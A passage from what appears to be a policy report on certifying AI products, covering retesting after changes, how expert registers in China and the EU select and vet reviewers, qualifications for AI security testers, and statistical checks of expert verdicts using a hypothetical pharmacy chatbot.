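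The researchers found at least one known flaw for 362 of the certificates, or about 7 percent. Fifty-nine percent of the flaws became public after the certification date. The true share of products with flaws is probably higher, because the matching was cautious and smartcard makers rarely report flaws to this database, which is why the researchers left smartcards out of the analysis.

Evaluators could not have found all of the 59 percent, since some of those flaws involved methods of attack that nobody knew at the time. The figure also depends on how long people have had to look for flaws. The other 41 percent may be more worrying, because those flaws were already public when the product got its certificate. Some may be false matches or lie outside the certificate's scope, but one vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public beforehand.

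More demanding evaluations seem to help with serious flaws. Products with higher assurance levels did not have significantly fewer known flaws (correlation −0.02), but their flaws were less severe on average (correlation −0.28). The evaluations may not have caused this difference, because vendors seek high levels for different kinds of products. Still, the result is consistent with close scrutiny removing some of the worst mistakes and leaving many smaller ones.

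One flaw can also affect many certificates at once. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a weakness in how certain Infineon chips generated secret keys. A warning sent to all EU members that June named two affected products. More than a hundred certificates referred to the chips in those products, but the certificate for Estonia's identity card did not. The card used a different certified chip with the same faulty software library, and Estonia's government did not learn of the danger until September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with the cards. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) later identified about a dozen certified components that at least 10 percent of all the certified products relied on.

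This problem is probably worse for AI products, because many chatbots run on the same few models. If someone discovers a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards, every certificate for a product built on that model may be in doubt at once. Certifiers would need a list showing which model each certified product uses, but the pharmacy chatbot's maker may not know that its supplier has switched versions.

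AI products change faster than chips. If a chatbot's maker edits its instructions once a month, a three-year certificate will cover 36 versions, only one of which the certifier has tested. More frequent tests reduce the risk but don't remove it. Even if the next test always catches a flaw that appears at a random time, the flaw will go unnoticed for an average of half the interval between tests. The average delay is about six weeks with quarterly tests, six months with annual tests and 18 months with a test every three years.

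### When to test again

A fixed expiry date is a crude way to deal with this, so schemes also require a new assessment after certain changes. Under TÜV Rheinland's rules, the holder must apply to the certifier when it changes a design or configuration that affects safety or performance. The certifier then compares the new version with the one it first certified. If it compared each version only with the previous one, many small changes could add up to a very different product without triggering a full review.

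The rule relies on the company to recognise which changes matter and to admit them. AIUC suggested a more specific list to the Financial Stability Board, including a new model version, new instructions or filters, extra tools or permissions, and a different group of customers. A bank or other user would then repeat only the affected tests if it could show that the rest of the system was unchanged. This is much harder to show for a language model than for conventional software. For example, an instruction to sound friendlier might also make the pharmacy chatbot less willing to refuse a dangerous request.

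A chatbot could need a new assessment even if its code has not changed. The AI Security Institute recommended testing again when outside developments give users new ways to bring out a model's abilities or get around its safeguards. TÜV Rheinland could suspend a product certificate if it heard about a new attack on the product's safeguards, but its scheme has no regular check that would find one.

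The institute also described how to limit the effort by starting with automated tests, which take a few days. If the results are surprising, people test more closely for one or two weeks, and in the most serious cases experts work for several weeks. A certifier could likewise run a quick automated test after every change and a longer one when the results shift. The institute did not know how often the quick tests would miss a problem that the longer ones would find, so a certifier would need to measure that before relying on the quick tests.

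Common Criteria also lets vendors make minor changes without a full evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these updates for products with known flaws. In one, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in place and told users to keep it switched off. In several others, the vendor argued that the flaw was outside the certificate's scope and gave its reasons in a document the public can't see. An AI scheme with a similar shortcut should publish vendors' reasons, or buyers won't be able to tell a harmless update from an evasion.

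Vendors want shortcuts because a full Common Criteria evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Slow retests can also make customers less safe. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot starts recommending double the correct dose of a painkiller. Its maker can repair the chatbot that afternoon and lose the certification, or leave the certified version running while waiting for approval. A good scheme would let the company make the repair first and mark the certificate as due for reassessment, one of the statuses that AIUC proposes for assurance records. The hospital would know that nobody outside the company had tested the new version.

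## How is an expert database built and run?

Someone has to judge whether the repair to the pharmacy chatbot is good enough for it to keep its certificate. This requires a pharmacist and a person who knows how people break language models, and a testing centre may employ neither. An expert database lists people the operator has already vetted, so the centre can form a panel without starting a new search for every case.

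No register specifically for AI security testing appears to publish its rules. The Chinese news site 钛媒体 (2026), reporting on the launch of the Shanghai platform, describes automated tests and mentions no register. Similar registers do publish their rules, and a testing service could borrow much from them. Haikou's market regulator set up a local register of certification and testing experts through *认证检测专家库管理暂行办法* (2024). The National Development and Reform Commission's *评标专家和评标专家库管理办法* (2025) governs much larger registers of experts who judge bids for public projects in China. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) created a small panel of AI scientists, and the Commission also keeps an open register of people who evaluate research proposals.

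| Register | What its experts do | Size | Who picks experts for a task | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haikou | Help the regulator oversee certifiers and laboratories | No number set | The regulator | Three years, renewable |
| Chinese bid evaluation | Judge bids for public projects | At least 2,000 per register | A random draw, with exceptions | Usually three to five years |
| EU scientific panel | Advise on enforcing the AI Act | At most 60 | The Commission, in consultation with the panel's chair | Two years, renewable |
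| Commission's evaluator register | Assess research proposals and monitor projects | Open-ended | Commission or agency staff | Open to applicants throughout 2021–2027 |

### Purpose and fields of expertise

The experts on Haikou's register mostly help the regulator inspect certification bodies and laboratories, investigate violations and handle complaints. They advise the regulator, which remains responsible for supervision. They may not use the position to promote their employer's business.

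Haikou's register has only two fields, one for certification and one for inspection and testing. Neither label would help an operator much in finding someone to judge an attack on a chatbot. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) lists eight fields for the EU panel, including testing what models can do, assessing risk, cyber attacks, and measuring the computing power used in training. Applicants had to show expertise in at least one. In the Commission's research register, experts describe their own expertise with keywords, according to Western Balkans Info Hub (2025). Keywords can keep up with a fast-moving subject, but the operator has to trust experts' descriptions of themselves.

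Shaanxi province groups experts by the kind of experience they have. *陕西公开征集组建“人工智能+制造”专家智库* (陕西日报, 2026) describes the province's call for experts in AI for manufacturing, whose subjects include AI standards and evaluation. One class is for senior technical staff who have put at least one AI project into use on a production line, another is for researchers and engineers with at least three years in a relevant area, and the third is for specialists in policy and strategy. Testing a pharmacy chatbot would benefit from a similar mix, since a researcher who can break the model may not know what customers ask at the counter.

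### Getting onto the register

In Haikou, people volunteer through an open call, with a recommendation from their employer. They submit a form with copies of their degrees and professional certificates. The regulator checks these and publishes a list of proposed names for public comment, and then its leaders make the final decision at a meeting. Publishing the list is an easy way to catch a false CV or an undisclosed business if someone who knows the candidate reads it.

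Candidates normally need at least a mid-level professional title or equivalent ability, and should be no older than 60. They should generally be registered certification auditors or officially appointed laboratory assessors. This requirement suits a register used to oversee certifiers, but it would exclude many people whose job is to find weaknesses in language models. The measures also require support for the Communist Party's policies, a clean record and respect for confidentiality.

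China's bid-evaluation rules are stricter about experience, requiring experts to have eight years' work in the field and a senior title or equivalent ability. The register's operator must also test or assess candidates' knowledge of the subject, the law and the electronic bidding system. Eight years is a long time in AI security, since chatbots based on large language models came into wide use only in late 2022. An operator could count earlier work in conventional cybersecurity, but would have to decide how much of it applies to AI.

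China's separate rules for government procurement show one way to relax the requirement. Qinghai's finance department (2026), in *关于公开征集政府采购评审专家的公告*, normally asks for eight years from people with a mid-level title, but accepts four from those with a master's degree in specialties where experts are scarce. This probably brings in people with more recent training, but it also puts the least experienced experts in the fields where the operator has the fewest others to compare them with.

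Applicants to the bid-evaluation registers must also submit a recommendation from their employer or, if retired, their last employer. An employer can confirm what work an applicant has done, which a certificate doesn't show. But many AI security researchers work for themselves, and an employer may not want to lend a good engineer to a public panel. Shaanxi avoids these problems by letting people apply on their own or be recommended by a local authority.

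The Commission took nearly a year to appoint its scientific panel, which is a long time in frontier AI. It opened the call on 16 June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Experts can join the Commission's research register at any time, and Shaanxi also planned to keep taking applications after its main call. An AI testing service would benefit from doing the same, because some of the people who will understand next year's attacks may still be students.

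### The EU's standing panel

The scientific panel advises the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its members need a doctorate or equivalent experience, and proven scientific impact in research on AI or its effects. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or the three other countries of the European Economic Area. Each of these countries should have between one and three members if it has suitable candidates. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers the one from the underrepresented gender.

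The European Commission filled all 60 seats, and its published list includes the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the AI policy researcher Markus Anderljung. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Forty-nine members are nationals of EU or other European Economic Area countries, one more than the minimum, and every one of those countries except Liechtenstein is represented. Most members work in academia, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Qualified candidates who were not selected go on a reserve list, so the Commission can replace a member without another year-long search.

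During their two-year terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest that might reasonably seem to affect their judgement, including relevant interests of close family. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a general-purpose model may pose a serious risk across the EU. An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes when all seats are filled. It can lead the Commission to demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or require changes. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer if a third of its members, or 20, agree. The AI Office decides whether to act on an alert or request, normally within two weeks, so the panel cannot order a remedy itself. In October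 2026, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself.

### Records and recusal

A register needs a file on each expert. The National Development and Reform Commission requires operators of bid-evaluation registers to keep a permanent electronic file of each expert's personal details, past cases, training and performance reviews. Haikou's regulator also records what its experts do, and experts must report changes to their details.

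For an AI testing service, the most useful part of the file would be a list of ties to companies. The EU panel's declaration form is a good model. It covers the past five years of jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and seats on decision-making or advisory bodies, as well as current investments. It also covers any support the applicant's research organisation has received from a company or other body with an interest in AI, which matters because a professor who has never taken money from a developer may still work in a laboratory that depends on one.

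Recusal means removing an expert from a case because of a conflict of interest. Under the Chinese bid-evaluation rules, experts must step aside on their own initiative when the law requires it. Those who do not may be fined and, in serious cases, barred from panels. Haikou's measures prohibit experts from using their position for private gain but have no detailed recusal procedure. In the EU, the panel's secretariat looks for and manages conflicts. Before the Commission has a panel member evaluate a model on its behalf, it checks whether this would affect the member's other panel work and, if so, reassigns that work.

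A duty to step aside over a conflict of interest relies on the expert to disclose it, and that expert has the most to gain from staying silent. An operator could ask both the expert and the chatbot's maker to list their ties, then compare the two lists with the register. It should also ask about ties to the maker's competitors, because a reviewer employed by a rival has a reason to be harsh and would see confidential details of the product.

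### Who picks the experts for a case?

China's bid-evaluation rules normally require experts to be drawn at random, which makes it hard for an official to favour a friend or for a bidder to know whom to lobby. The draw only helps if nobody can interfere with it. Since 2016, the finance ministry's *政府采购评审专家管理办法* has required managing a register to be kept separate from using it. A draft from Beijing's human resources bureau (2026) gives the bureau control over appointments and reviews, puts a trading centre in charge of the draw, and has the departments responsible for each industry investigate complaints.

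Random draws can produce panels that don't know enough about the subject. If a register has 40 AI experts and eight of them understand attacks on chatbots, a random panel of three would include none of the eight about half the time (4,960 of the 9,880 possible panels). *基于用户画像的高校采购评审专家推荐算法* (房志明, 吴鑫卓, 林原 and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm meant to reduce this problem in university procurement by comparing profiles of experts and projects. In a test on about six years of one university's records, the algorithm improved the match between drawn experts and projects. But an algorithm trained on past choices could also learn past favouritism.

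The national rules make an exception for projects so complex or specialised that randomly drawn experts would struggle. The buyer can then choose the experts directly and report this to the supervising authority. Many AI security cases could qualify, so a service that copied the rule might use the exception most of the time.

An official can choose experts who fit the task better than those picked by a random draw. The European Research Executive Agency's *Become an evaluator of EU research projects* describes picking the people with "the most suitable profile" from the Commission's register. Staff can also balance the group. UKRO (2023), the British research office in Brussels, lists experience, languages, geography, gender, and the mix of business and academia among the criteria, along with regular rotation to bring in newcomers. A random draw can't do this without a separate draw for each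 category of expert. But an official who wants a certain answer can choose someone likely to give it. For the EU panel, the Commission has to consult the chair before it assigns a task, which gives at least one outsider a chance to object.

The European Research Council goes further and has scientists choose its evaluators. Its Scientific Council invites them, so people can't register for the role, according to ufsn.dk's *How to Become an Expert Evaluator in Horizon Europe*. This should produce distinguished evaluators, but people tend to know others who resemble them, and talented outsiders can't apply.

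In many commercial assessments, including those in Singapore's sandbox, the applicant chooses the testers. The applicant knows its product and can avoid testers who lack the right skills or work for a competitor. But testers who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. A public service could instead let the applicant only object to an expert, for a stated reason, before the panel starts work.

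Some of these methods can be combined. With the register of 40, the service could draw one person from the eight chatbot specialists and two from the other 32. Every panel would then have a specialist, but each specialist's chance of being drawn would rise from 7.5 percent in a simple draw to 12.5 percent. The other two members could also outvote the specialist despite understanding less about the problem. Haikou's measures help by letting experts insist that the conclusion record their dissent, and by letting them refuse to sign a conclusion they disagree with.

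### When only seven people are eligible

Now suppose that only 12 people on the register know the field the pharmacy chatbot needs, and five have ties to its maker. After they step aside, seven remain. The number of ways to choose three people from seven is:

(7 × 6 × 5) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 35

Each expert appears in 15 of the 35 possible panels, and so has a 3/7 chance of sitting, or about 43 percent. With 40 eligible experts, there would be 9,880 possible three-person panels, and each expert's chance would fall to 3/40, or 7.5 percent.

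The maker can work out much of this for itself, because it knows the field and which five people have worked for it or taken its money. Those five should still be recused, but recusing them leaves the maker fewer people to win over. It could invite the other seven to a conference, offer to fund their research or be friendly to them, perhaps long before it applies for a certificate. The table shows how likely a random draw of three is to include people it has won over.

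| What the maker achieves | Seven eligible | Forty eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Courts one expert, who then sits on the panel | 43% | 7.5% |
| Courts three experts, and at least one sits | 89% | 21% |
| Courts three experts, and they form a majority | 37% | 1.1% |

If 40 experts were eligible instead of seven, the maker would have to court seven of them, rather than one, for roughly the same chance of reaching the panel. Courting experts doesn't always change their votes, and much of it is ordinary professional life, so these figures show the opportunity for corruption, not actual corruption.

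Experts in a small group also serve often. If the service has 20 such cases a year and the same seven people are eligible each time, each will sit on eight or nine panels. They will come to know the companies and one another. The bid-evaluation rules let operators set a minimum interval between draws, which works well in a register of 2,000. Here, resting the last three panel members would leave four people and only four possible panels.

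The better remedy is to enlarge the group. If one bid-evaluation register has too few experts, the operator must draw from other registers, and the rules encourage remote work across regions. An expert from Bozhou told 环球网, a Chinese news site, that he often used to turn down distant cases because he had no time to travel, but can now do them from a local office. AI tests suit remote work well if the service can keep the model and the test questions secure. A service can also recruit to fill a specific gap. In July 2026, community.era.gv.at (2026) carried a call for people with practical experience in areas such as cybersecurity and emergency response to join the Commission's register.

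A large register can also run short of eligible reviewers if too many of its experts share an employer. China's housing ministry (2026) limits each firm to three people when it recruits reviewers for a national award for engineers. Without such a limit, one large AI company could supply half the specialists, and all of them would have to step aside whenever that company applied.

### Experts without industry ties

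AI security specialties have few experts, partly because so many of the people who know how advanced models work have built them for a company. One class of Shaanxi's register is open only to employees of major manufacturers or AI suppliers. These experts know which problems arise on a real production line, but they may be asked to evaluate solutions sold by their employers or their employers' rivals, so recusals need careful handling.

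The EU relaxed its conflict-of-interest rule for panel members. The October 2024 draft would have required them to have no conflicts of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The final version requires independence from AI providers and covers only current jobs and contracts, so a person who left a developer the week before applying could be eligible, although the declaration would show the job. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) includes industry among the panel's areas of experience.

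A total ban on industry ties is hard to sustain. Suppose 10 of the 12 experts in the example have some tie to the AI industry, including five with ties to the chatbot's maker. Case-by-case recusal would leave seven experts, while a total ban would leave two, too few for a panel. A service could still ask people with ties to explain technical points to the panel without giving them a vote. It could also require a waiting period after someone leaves a developer, so that they have time to sell their shares and their loyalty weakens, but each extra year would exclude some of the people with the most current knowledge.

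Even the EU's panel may give the Commission only a short list to choose from when a case needs an expert in biological weapons or the theft of model weights. If its 60 members were spread evenly over the eight fields, with one field each, there would be seven or eight people per field, though many members probably cover several. In June 2026, the Commission was also asking for advice on how qualified and independent outside evaluation organisations should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

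### Secret panels and public ones

China's bid-evaluation rules keep panel members' names confidential, and officials who leak them face discipline. Anhui province goes further with what it calls double-blind evaluation. Experts know which centre to go to but not which project they will judge, and they work at separate desks away from the bidders and the buyer. 环球网 reported that Anhui evaluated 2,759 projects this way in 2024 with no objections or complaints about the evaluation. That is encouraging, but the report gives no complaint rate for ordinary evaluations, and a bidder who had won over an expert would be unlikely to complain.

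The EU publishes its panel members' names, CVs and declarations of interest, so anyone can compare a declaration with a member's publications or company records and report anything missing. Publishing these details is safer for this panel than for a panel of three, because a developer trying to stop a qualified alert would have to influence far more people.

For the pharmacy chatbot, secrecy would work less well than it does for bridges and office furniture. The maker can guess the seven names, and an expert may recognise the chatbot from its first few answers. Secrecy also prevents the maker from pointing out that a reviewer works for a competitor. As a reasonable compromise, the service could publish the whole register with its declarations, let the applicant object to people on it in advance, and withhold the names of the three chosen until the decision is final. Publishing the names afterwards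 would let others look for patterns across cases. Some experts may want to stay anonymous because they fear lawsuits or harassment, and the service would have to decide whether the openness is worth losing them.

### Pay

Haikou pays its experts a set rate for each task. For bid evaluation, the register's operator sets the rates, and an expert who takes anything beyond the fee faces a fine. When payment goes through the register, experts don't have to ask the company under review for money, although the company may still fund the service.

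The Commission pays research evaluators by the day. They can't earn more than €90,000 in any four consecutive years, excluding travel and similar costs, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026). This limit keeps people from depending on the work and makes room for new evaluators, but it could cause problems in a specialty with few experts. In the example with 20 cases a year, if experts earned €3,000 for each case they worked on, all seven would reach the limit after about three and a half years.

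Members of the EU's scientific panel get paid only for work on tasks that the AI Office has requested. They can prepare a qualified alert on their own initiative, but that work appears to be unpaid. A professor with a full teaching load might therefore put off preparing alerts, the work for which the panel's independence matters most.

### Review and removal

Operators of bid-evaluation registers must review every expert each year and publish the criteria. These include whether the expert responds when drawn, follows the rules, judges fairly, attends training and cooperates with investigations. Experts can challenge the result, and the operator has 30 days to reply. The operator removes experts who fail and tells the employer that recommended them.

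Beijing's human resources bureau (北京市人力资源和社会保障局) proposed a points system for experts in a 2023 draft. Under the draft, experts start with 100 points and lose them for faults. At 90 points they must explain themselves in an interview, at 80 they are suspended from panels for three months, and at 60 they are removed from the database. Experts who correct a fault and avoid new ones for 12 months can apply to get the points back. A points system is more predictable than a general judgement of character, and the small steps let the operator act before a problem becomes serious.

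The accuracy of an expert's judgement is much harder to score than their conduct. Most of the national criteria cover conduct, so an expert can score well and still approve a dangerous chatbot. Anhui's rules on bid evaluation (2024) add some automatic checks on the verdicts. The system raises an alert when experts disagree on facts, when one expert's scores differ greatly from the others', or when the same bidder repeatedly wins with the same expert evaluating. An unusual score may come from the only expert who understood the problem, so an alert should lead to a discussion rather than a penalty.

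Repeated pairings are also a poor warning sign in a specialty with few experts. If the chatbot's maker applies four times and the same seven experts are eligible each time, each expert has a 57 percent chance of serving at least twice. With 40 eligible experts, the chance is 3 percent.

Haikou's regulator removes experts who no longer meet the requirements, become too ill to serve, break the law or seriously violate professional ethics. It also removes those who fail to do their duties at least twice without a good reason, and anyone unsuitable for some other reason. The last ground is so broad that it could be used against an expert whose findings are unwelcome, and the measures provide no appeal. Shenzhen's city government (深圳市人民政府) gives bid evaluators more protection by publishing decisions against them and allowing ten working days to appeal.

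Guizhou province permanently excludes people from its expert database if they take bribes, lie about their qualifications or collect other experts' details for an illegal purpose, according to 贵州省发展和改革委员会, its development and reform commission. It also makes experts with poor scores less likely to be drawn, and removes anyone who has not taken part in an evaluation for two years. The two-year rule would be a mistake for AI security, because an expert in a rare kind of attack might wait three years for a case and then be the only person who can judge it.

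Bid evaluators in China remain responsible for their decisions for life, even after they retire or leave the register. This encourages care, but it could deter good people from AI work, where a safeguard that looked sound in 2026 may later be defeated by a method nobody had thought of. It would be fairer to judge experts on what they could have known at the time.

All of these rules are harder to enforce in specialties with few experts. If the service removes one of the seven experts in the chatbot example, only 20 panels remain possible, and each of the other six experts will sit on half the cases. The operator may be tempted to keep a careless expert because it has no replacement, so it should recruit replacements before it needs them.

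## How is the competence of testers and experts checked?

A good CV and a clean conduct record don't show whether an expert is careless, so an operator that wants to remove careless experts needs another way to identify them. The same problem applies to testing firms. Some schemes qualify firms and others certify individuals, but customers mostly want to know whether the verdicts are right, which requires a separate check of the verdicts.

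### Qualifying a firm

In June 2026 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), a national body that tests the security of IT products, issued a guide for firms that want its qualification in AI security services. The qualification has five levels, from "basic execution" to "continuous improvement", and the guide covers the lowest. Its main demands are:

- **Staff:** at least four full-time registered information security professionals, and a fairly stable technical team whose core members know the theory of AI security and have some work experience
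- **Tools:** fixed premises, an advanced environment for development, testing or simulation, and the equipment the work needs
- **Past work:** experience in AI security services, and no project in the past two years that failed its acceptance check

The firm must also be able to carry out 12 security processes, three each for models, data, the environment a model runs in, and applications. They range from classifying data to blocking risks in a live application. Much of this work involves protecting systems rather than testing them, so the qualification isn't specifically for testers.

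CNITSEC's assessors read the firm's project records, interview its staff and watch them operate their tools and test environments. A panel of experts then considers whether the evidence is sufficient and the assessors' conclusion reasonable. The firm pays 36,000 yuan, 21,000 for the review and 15,000 for three years of annual fees. The process should take no more than six months, not counting delays over missing documents, contracts and payment. CNITSEC can suspend or cancel the certificate if the firm breaks the rules.

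Four is the only number in the staffing rules. The guide's other criteria are "sufficient" people and "advanced" equipment, which leave much to the assessors' judgment. The clean record over two years is weaker evidence than it looks, because a customer who can't judge a security test may accept a poor one. Watching the staff at work is probably the most informative part of the assessment. Assessors would learn more if they planted flaws in a model and counted how many the firm found, but the guide doesn't mention this.

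Another new scheme, launched by the cybersecurity industry body CREST on 28 July 2026, offers accreditation for "AI-enabled penetration testing". A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses. The scheme covers testing done with AI, not testing of AI, though buyers could easily misread the name. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) describes it as an optional addition to CREST's existing standard, for firms that want to show they use AI responsibly in this work. An accredited firm might use AI to search a bank's network for flaws but have no experience of attacking a chatbot.

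The scheme still meets a need, because 69 percent of the security providers in a CREST report were already using AI in their daily services. CREST can also act against firms that behave badly through its existing complaints and disciplinary process. Poireault reported in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026) that the first ten firms were accredited by early September. A pharmacy that wants someone to attack its chatbot to test its security would learn more from Singapore's accreditation of testers, which is for firms that test AI applications.

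### Certifying a person

The China Cybersecurity Review, Certification and Market Regulation Big Data Center awarded the country's first AI safety officer certificates in June 2026. The certificate covers governance, risk management, technical protection, law and ethics. According to People's Daily Online (2026), the first holders are managers, technical experts and heads of compliance in industries such as finance, telecoms and the internet. Their roles suggest that the certificate is for people who order tests and act on the reports within a company, so it may be less useful for choosing who runs the tests.

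ISC2, the American non-profit behind the widely used CISSP security qualification, plans an AI security certificate for early 2027. It surveyed 10,000 professionals about what the job involves and sought 3,000 volunteers to sit a trial exam in December 2026. Only one of the exam's six domains, on threats, testing and lifecycle management, has testing in its title.

Candidates for ISC2's planned AI security certification need four years of paid full-time experience in cybersecurity or AI, including two in cybersecurity and one in at least two of the exam's domains. But CISSP or any of five other ISC2 certificates can replace the whole experience requirement (Poireault, 2026, *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*). A network security manager who holds one of these certificates but has never worked on AI could therefore qualify by passing the exam.

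An exam can show that a candidate knows what prompt injection is, can choose a suitable safeguard and understands the relevant law. This matters because a tester who has never heard of an attack is unlikely to try it. But examiners need an answer key, so they can't directly test whether someone will find a flaw that nobody has described. A practical exam in which candidates look for flaws hidden in a chatbot comes closer, though it still only covers the kinds of flaws the examiners thought of.

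ISC2's trial should help it find out whether the exam gives consistent scores. To learn whether high scorers find more flaws at work, ISC2 would have to track their job performance.

A record of finding new flaws in real systems is better evidence, though it favours people who have had the time and access to look for them. A service can also estimate roughly how many flaws its testers miss by having two of them test the same system separately. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second tester found half of the first tester's flaws, so if they also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The two found 25 between them, which leaves about five that both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. With software the estimate will often be too low, because both testers tend to find the easy flaws and miss the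 hard ones.

### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government has had to decide which kind of check to promote. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. They employed an estimated 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Customers had little to help them choose among these firms. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had not accredited any of the organisations that issued them.

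DSIT projected that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fall, which would take growth of about 30 percent a year for 11 years. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, a notice from Britain's professional body for IT, repeats this projection and quotes Sue Daley of the trade association techUK, who sees potential for six-fold growth in a decade. The two forecasts are far apart, so neither is a firm basis for planning how many testers the country will need.

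The department considered certifying the processes that assurance firms use, accrediting the firms, and certifying or registering individuals. Certifying AI products was outside the scope of the work.

For example, a firm with a certified process would have a quality mark for its bias audits. Customers would know better what they were buying, and British firms could use the mark to sell abroad because it would rest on international standards. DSIT's main objections were cost and timing. It cited a survey in which many firms opted out of Common Criteria certification because of the price. Assurance firms also combine processes differently for each customer. A certificate could suggest that experts agree on how to test AI when they don't, and make it harder for a firm to update its methods.

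Accreditation could give firms a mark of credibility, but DSIT thought general requirements would be hard to write because the firms' services vary so much. There were also few standards to build on. UKAS was running a pilot for bodies that certify AI management systems and has since described that work as still in development.

DSIT concluded that professionalisation had the greatest potential in the near term. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) explains that this usually includes training or certification and can also involve codes of conduct and membership bodies. DSIT reached its conclusion partly by ruling out the alternatives, but its doubts about certifying processes also apply to certifying people. If experts haven't agreed on how to test a chatbot, an examiner will struggle to say what a good tester should know. DSIT partly accepted this. It considered a regulated professional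 body premature, and promised a consortium to lay the foundations, a skills framework, a study of the information assessors need, and the £11 million innovation fund.

BCS leads the consortium, which started in June 2026 for an initial year. Its members include UKAS, the standards body BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for the country's measurement standards. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in that year, including the skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics, probably backed by a professional register. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) names AI auditing as the likely starting point for professional certification.

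The government changed soon afterwards, and the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reshuffled the cabinet on 20 July (Woollacott, 2026, *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*). The roadmap's web page is now labelled as dating from the Starmer government, but the work has continued under the same AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the official in charge of AI adoption policy works in a Department for Business, Innovation, Science & Trade. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported progress on the code, the skills framework and the information study, but the industry still had no agreed framework.

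The innovation fund has changed more. DSIT had promised to open it for applications in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still describing it as about to open. In January, the government had announced that a new Centre for AI Measurement, run by NPL, would deliver the fund's objectives. Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement site, lists NPL's contract at £10.5 million before tax, and a DSIT notice (2026) shows that it was awarded directly for four years from April 2026. IT Pro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the contract comes out of that money, little is left for separate grants, and firms will depend on the centre for support.

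The centre could still help with checking competence, because it is hard to say who tests well without an agreed way to measure the results. It asked for evidence by 9 October on which testing problems to address first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). NPL scheduled the official launch for 10 November.

A week after that date, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, proposed returning to checks on firms. They want the AI Security Institute to help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS to certify firms that meet them. Government buyers would then have a list of suppliers. This avoids one of DSIT's objections, because requirements for one kind of work are easier to write than ones for the whole market. But the institute would need a wider mandate, and its staff would have less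 time for their own tests.

### Checking the verdicts

A seeded case is one that the operator mixes in with an expert's normal work, already knowing the correct verdict. For the pharmacy chatbot, an operator could slip in an answer that recommends twice the maximum dose of paracetamol and see whether the expert flags it. The operator should also seed some clean answers, or an expert who flags everything will get a perfect score.

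A small number of seeded violations can identify only very careless experts. If an expert catches 16 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. If an expert sits on eight cases a year, with five seeded violations in each, and catches 32 of the 40, the range narrows to 65 to 90 percent. The operator should therefore wait for results from several cases before removing anyone, unless the mistakes are dangerous.

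Seeded cases also give experts feedback they rarely get otherwise. Testers usually hear whether the developer could reproduce a flaw they reported, but they may never find out about one they missed. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts' intuition is reliable when their field has regular patterns and they have had long practice with feedback.

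In a proficiency test, an organiser gives the same known cases to several laboratories or assessors and compares their results. Suppose five laboratories grade the same 500 answers. Four report between 40 and 50 violations, and the fifth reports 18. The choice of questions can't explain the gap, since it was the same for all five. The fifth laboratory is probably too lenient, but the other four may share an overly strict reading of the rules, so the organiser needs to settle the correct verdicts beforehand.

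The organiser can test attackers in a similar way by planting ten weaknesses in a chatbot and counting how many each laboratory finds. A laboratory that knows it is being tested may assign its best people, so it would be better to have an ordinary customer submit some of these chatbots.

### How much do two experts agree?

Most real cases have no settled answer, but the operator can still have two experts grade the same responses separately and measure how often they agree. In this example, they grade 100 of the pharmacy chatbot's responses.

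| | Second expert: violation | Second expert: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: violation | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| First expert: clean | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 percent of the answers, which sounds good. But most of the answers are clean, so they would agree often even if they flagged 15 answers each at random. The chance that both would flag the same answer is 0.15 × 0.15, and the chance that both would pass it is 0.85 × 0.85. Together these give the agreement expected by chance:

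0.0225 + 0.7225 = 0.745, or 74.5 percent

Cohen's kappa measures how far the experts get from chance towards perfect agreement:

(0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255 = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The lower figure reflects a real problem, because the experts agreed on only 10 of the 20 answers that at least one of them flagged.

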